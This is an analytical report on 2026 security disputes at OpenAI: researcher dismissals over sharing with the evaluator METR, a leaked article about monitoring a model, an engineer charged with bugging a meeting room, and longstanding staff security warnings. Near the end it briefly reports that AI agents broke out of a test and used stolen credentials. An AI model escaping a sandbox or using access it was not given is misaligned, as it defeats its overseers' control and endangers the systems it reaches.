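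OpenAI could also let someone independent check the evidence. Neither side appears to have published the records that would settle the matter. The researchers sent their letter to committees that oversee safety at the company, and a director who had no part in the decision could compare the logs with the policies without publishing either. The result would not satisfy everyone, but it would be more useful than further argument on X.

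### The article about Astra

On 1 September The Information published an article about a secret technique behind the Astra model and the concerns it had raised. In their letter, the three denied leaking concerns to the publication about OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra.

OpenAI has not publicly accused them of leaking to the press. According to Forlini, they were responding to "various versions of events circulating" among staff, so the denial seems to respond to a rumour rather than a formal charge. Their word is the only direct evidence that they did not leak. OpenAI's silence supports their denial a little, because a proven leak to the press would have been much easier to explain to the public than an unspecified breach of trust.

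The article may still have prompted the investigation. OpenAI dismissed the three about four weeks after it appeared, and the company reportedly has leak-tracing software. Balesni worked on preserving the ability to monitor AI, so he could easily have been on a list of people who knew about the problem, whether or not he spoke to anyone. But this is an inference from timing and subject, and no source has said that the article started the investigation or that OpenAI used the software in it.

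### Has the case made staff afraid to talk?

The three wrote that the dismissals, and OpenAI's internal and public statements about them, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang warned those still at OpenAI that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

They are well placed to hear from former colleagues, but they are also defending their reputations. Forlini found continuing debate among OpenAI's staff, which suggests they were at least talking to one another. A survey of employees, or named people describing a concern they had decided to keep to themselves, would be much stronger evidence of a chilling effect.

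The mechanism is still plausible. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid doing it, so it would be sensible for them to avoid anything similar, including much ordinary work with auditors. OpenAI's vagueness may frighten staff more than the dismissals do. The company could reduce the problem without discussing the three by telling employees what they may give an outside evaluator, what needs approval and who can approve it.

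Some of the caution would be useful. OpenAI would be more secure if its engineers were more careful about sending diagrams of its internal systems to anyone outside the company. But it would be harmful if they also stopped answering auditors' questions fully.

Suppose METR returns to the company for another six days, and an evaluator asks an engineer how a test environment connects to the internet. In August the engineer might have replied within the hour. Now the engineer asks her manager, who asks a lawyer, and the answer takes two days. The wait uses up a third of METR's visit, even though nobody has refused to help or broken a promise. METR would notice such a change sooner than anyone else outside the company and knows what Korbak told it, so its account would be better evidence than either side's statements.

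The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". The accounts of the dispute do not report that OpenAI has cancelled or rewritten METR's contract. Blumenthal's letter shows that complaints about METR's access predate the dismissals, so if OpenAI gives METR less access in future, the dismissals will be only one possible reason.

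In September, however, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models, and OpenAI signed the White House accord on independent evaluation in the week of the dismissals. Nolan thought this made OpenAI's position awkward, because the company was separating permitted from forbidden sharing just as the industry had begun to invite such groups in. Evaluators need employees who will explain what they are looking at, and a contract that gives METR access to offices and systems can't do much to reassure employees who have become nervous.

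### How outsiders reacted

Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send the company a demand for transparency. He wrote this before the researchers had spoken publicly or anyone outside knew what they had shared.

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he didn't know what the employees had disclosed or to whom. He thought that no law protected disclosures to a private safety organisation and that probably none should, but he added that this did not make the dismissals right.

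Bullock's caution was the better response to the evidence available at the time. It still applies to most of the case, though "whistleblower" is an odd word for Korbak given how he describes his job. If he is right, he was talking to an investigator his employer had hired, not going around his employer to warn anybody. The dispute would then be about how an authorised channel is supposed to work, which whistleblower law was not written to address.

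Government investigators may learn more than the researchers could tell the public. In the week of the dismissals, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency with a subpoena can get documents that an employee could be fired for sharing, but it usually has to know what to ask for, and it often learns that from the company's employees.

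### A resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September, three weeks before the dismissals, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

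Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power, and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. These are opinions and forecasts, and the report mentions no allegation that he leaked anything. Two current Anthropic employees replied publicly that they agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for regulation before, also agreed and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

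He therefore reached a far larger audience than most technical reports do, but gave that audience less information it could check. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in examined one specific failure and depended on people such as Korbak to explain OpenAI's systems. If researchers conclude that broad warnings are safe but detailed cooperation with auditors is not, the public will hear more warnings backed by less evidence.

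The contrast doesn't show that Anthropic is more tolerant than OpenAI. Coxon had already resigned, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to keep him. OpenAI says the three people it dismissed broke rules on handling information, and nobody has said that of Coxon. The two Anthropic employees who agreed with him are slightly better evidence of tolerance, since they could still have lost their jobs. A fair comparison would require a case in which an Anthropic researcher shared technical details with an evaluator without clear permission.

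### The recorder behind the television

Around 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in one of the company's San Francisco buildings. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. The Department of Justice reported these details in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which announced charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025.

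Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. According to the complaint, Alfozan had no authority to enter it or take part in meetings there. The charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. No court has convicted him. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, described more of the allegations:

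| Date in 2026 | What the complaint alleges |
|---|---|
| Before 28 September | Alfozan uses a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of its leaders |
| 24 to 30 September | A chatbot account linked to his wife sends prompts about building a "continuous audio recorder", improving "live listening" and encrypting a memory card |
| 27 to 28 September | The same account asks about the specific device and gives its MAC address, an identifying number unique to a piece of hardware |
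| 5 October | Alfozan enters the room and appears to look behind the television; OpenAI's security staff find his unattended bag in another room, with a second, similar recorder in it |

Cameras had also recorded him near the room on several dates before staff found the device. That alone would mean little, because many people walk past a conference room. Looking behind the television and carrying a similar recorder are more suspicious. The strongest allegation probably concerns the MAC address. If the address in the chatbot prompt matches the recorder OpenAI found, whoever typed it had almost certainly handled the device or its packaging. Prosecutors would still have to show that Alfozan typed the prompt, because the account was linked to his wife.

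Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reported that Alfozan, his wife and another family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia through Istanbul. Agents arrested him on 9 October, the day OpenAI defended the dismissals on X. The Justice Department announced the arrest four days later.

It isn't clear what the device recorded or whether any recordings left the building. If it only stored sound, someone would have had to return to collect it, which would explain a visit to the television on 5 October. But the prompts about "live listening" suggest that at least one person was interested in listening remotely.

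If the allegations are true, an insider went beyond his authorised access. He entered the building with a badge and could use a company tool to look up information about its rooms. OpenAI had reportedly introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas by summer 2025, so either the scans did not cover this room or somebody got around them.

The device also shows a weakness in small meetings. Executives who are tired of leaks from all-hands meetings may move delicate subjects into a room with six people, but a hidden recorder lets an outsider hear everything they say. If the recording had then reached a newspaper, investigators working from a list of attendees would have suspected six innocent people.

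### How security teams search a room

Specialists look for hidden devices by inspecting furniture, sockets, ceiling panels and anything else that could conceal or power a recorder. They scan for unexpected radio signals and check the office network for unfamiliar equipment. They may also use a detector that sends out a radio signal and picks up the response from electronic components, even in a device that is switched off.

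A radio scan is unlikely to detect a recorder that stores sound without transmitting it. The component detector is of limited use on a television, which is full of electronics. Power is a common problem for hidden recorders, and the USB port could have supplied it for as long as the television kept the port switched on.

The most reliable way to find a device like this one is probably to have a person look behind the screen. A company can make that search easier by blocking spare ports, photographing the back of each piece of equipment, and checking the equipment against the photograph before important meetings. These steps are inexpensive for a handful of executive rooms, but repeating them in every meeting room of a large company would be tedious, and people tend to do tedious checks badly.

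OpenAI staff allegedly found the device about two days after somebody installed it. That speed is encouraging, since Google took far longer to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads. Why the staff looked behind the television isn't known, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the device through a routine search or by luck.

### Spying, business or both

US officials quickly presented the case as a national security matter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats", and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called such cases a counterintelligence priority. The complaint does not allege spying, according to *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by Al-Monitor.

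In a filing on 18 October, prosecutors also alleged that Alfozan was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. They wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. The next day, Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail as a flight risk.

Prosecutors also said his wife and infant son had left for Saudi Arabia in October on business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Alfozan had also allegedly used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and work out which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing described in a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees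 warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

These allegations have more than one possible explanation. A man collecting information for a government might ask which executives would meet its ministers, but so might a man hoping to join a Saudi venture that wanted to do business with OpenAI. The tickets suggest that someone with official connections was willing to help the family move, but they don't show what, if anything, that person expected in return.

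By late November the espionage theory looked weaker. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, asked the court to release him and wrote that prosecutors had admitted they "found no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that he still had considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia, and that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was over. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) describes both arguments, relaying CNBC's reporting.

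On 24 November Tse granted Alfozan release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. He cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan had been spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reported a further allegation the same day, that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

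The new allegation and the admission that Rizk quoted may both be true. Copying a company's files can break its rules without being theft of a trade secret, and prosecutors may not yet know what the files were worth or where they went. The bail decision is also weak evidence about the recorder. Tse was deciding whether Alfozan would come back to court, and the charge does not require proof that a foreign government was involved.

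A judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions but left his theft convictions in place. Alfozan could likewise be guilty of bugging a room without having any connection to Saudi intelligence, or he could be innocent of both. A company can decide how to protect its meeting rooms without knowing which is true, because the same checks would find a recorder planted by a spy or by an ambitious engineer.

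### Warnings from before ChatGPT

Several former OpenAI employees said the discovery did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters for its 4 November report that staff had raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to top executives and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

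The staff had argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Much of the problem was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Some employees also worried about research documents on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code.

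OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights or all of the company's code. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The accounts may describe different years, so a complaint from 2022 could have been accurate then but out of date by 2026.

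They may also help explain how OpenAI's project compartments worked in practice. If some of a closed project's code was in a repository that many others could read, the compartment would have restricted what people could discuss more than what they could read. The size of this gap depends on how much work OpenAI had moved elsewhere, which outsiders can't check.

The shared repository was so dense and complicated that a would-be thief might have struggled to find anything useful in it. AI agents have removed much of this accidental protection, because they can search a huge body of code and explain what it does. The internal tool that Alfozan allegedly questioned about executives' travel likewise lets a thief find information without knowing where to look. Questions put to a company tool do leave a record, though, and prosecutors were able to describe some of his.

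The device does not prove that the warnings were right. They concerned code, documents and access, and no change to a repository would have stopped somebody from plugging a recorder into a television. The engineer's alleged use of the staff tool fits the warnings better, since it suggests that he could learn about executives' plans without any obvious need to know. Former employees can easily say afterwards that they saw trouble coming. The reports of meetings with executives and directors are stronger evidence than the lack of surprise, because the employees raised their concerns years earlier and at some risk to themselves.

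Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, blamed the problem on competition, writing on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". His explanation fits the complaint that OpenAI's management was watching its rivals, and it would apply to most of those rivals too. Security may also delay work at a company planning to go public, although investors have reason to worry about stolen secrets as well.

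### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI had begun to devote more resources to security before anyone found the recorder. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Two people said he had recently taken charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems.

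The recording device can't have caused the reassignment, which happened at least a month earlier. The summer's incidents with AI agents are a more likely reason. The agents had broken out of a test and used stolen credentials, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only weeks before the engineers moved. This is an inference from timing, but it also explains the choice of production engineers better than a fear of hidden microphones would, because they can repair access controls and isolate systems but would not normally search conference rooms.

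Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". She didn't name a new measure, and it is unclear whether she meant the arrest, the dismissals or something else.

Any tightening of security that staff have noticed since October will be hard to trace to one event. A manager who now refuses to share a document with METR may be thinking of Korbak, of Alfozan or of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Room searches and better control over who can enter would help most against hidden recorders, while stronger isolation of test systems would help most against escaped agents. Neither threat is a reason to tell a safety researcher less about a model or an outside investigator less about an accident.
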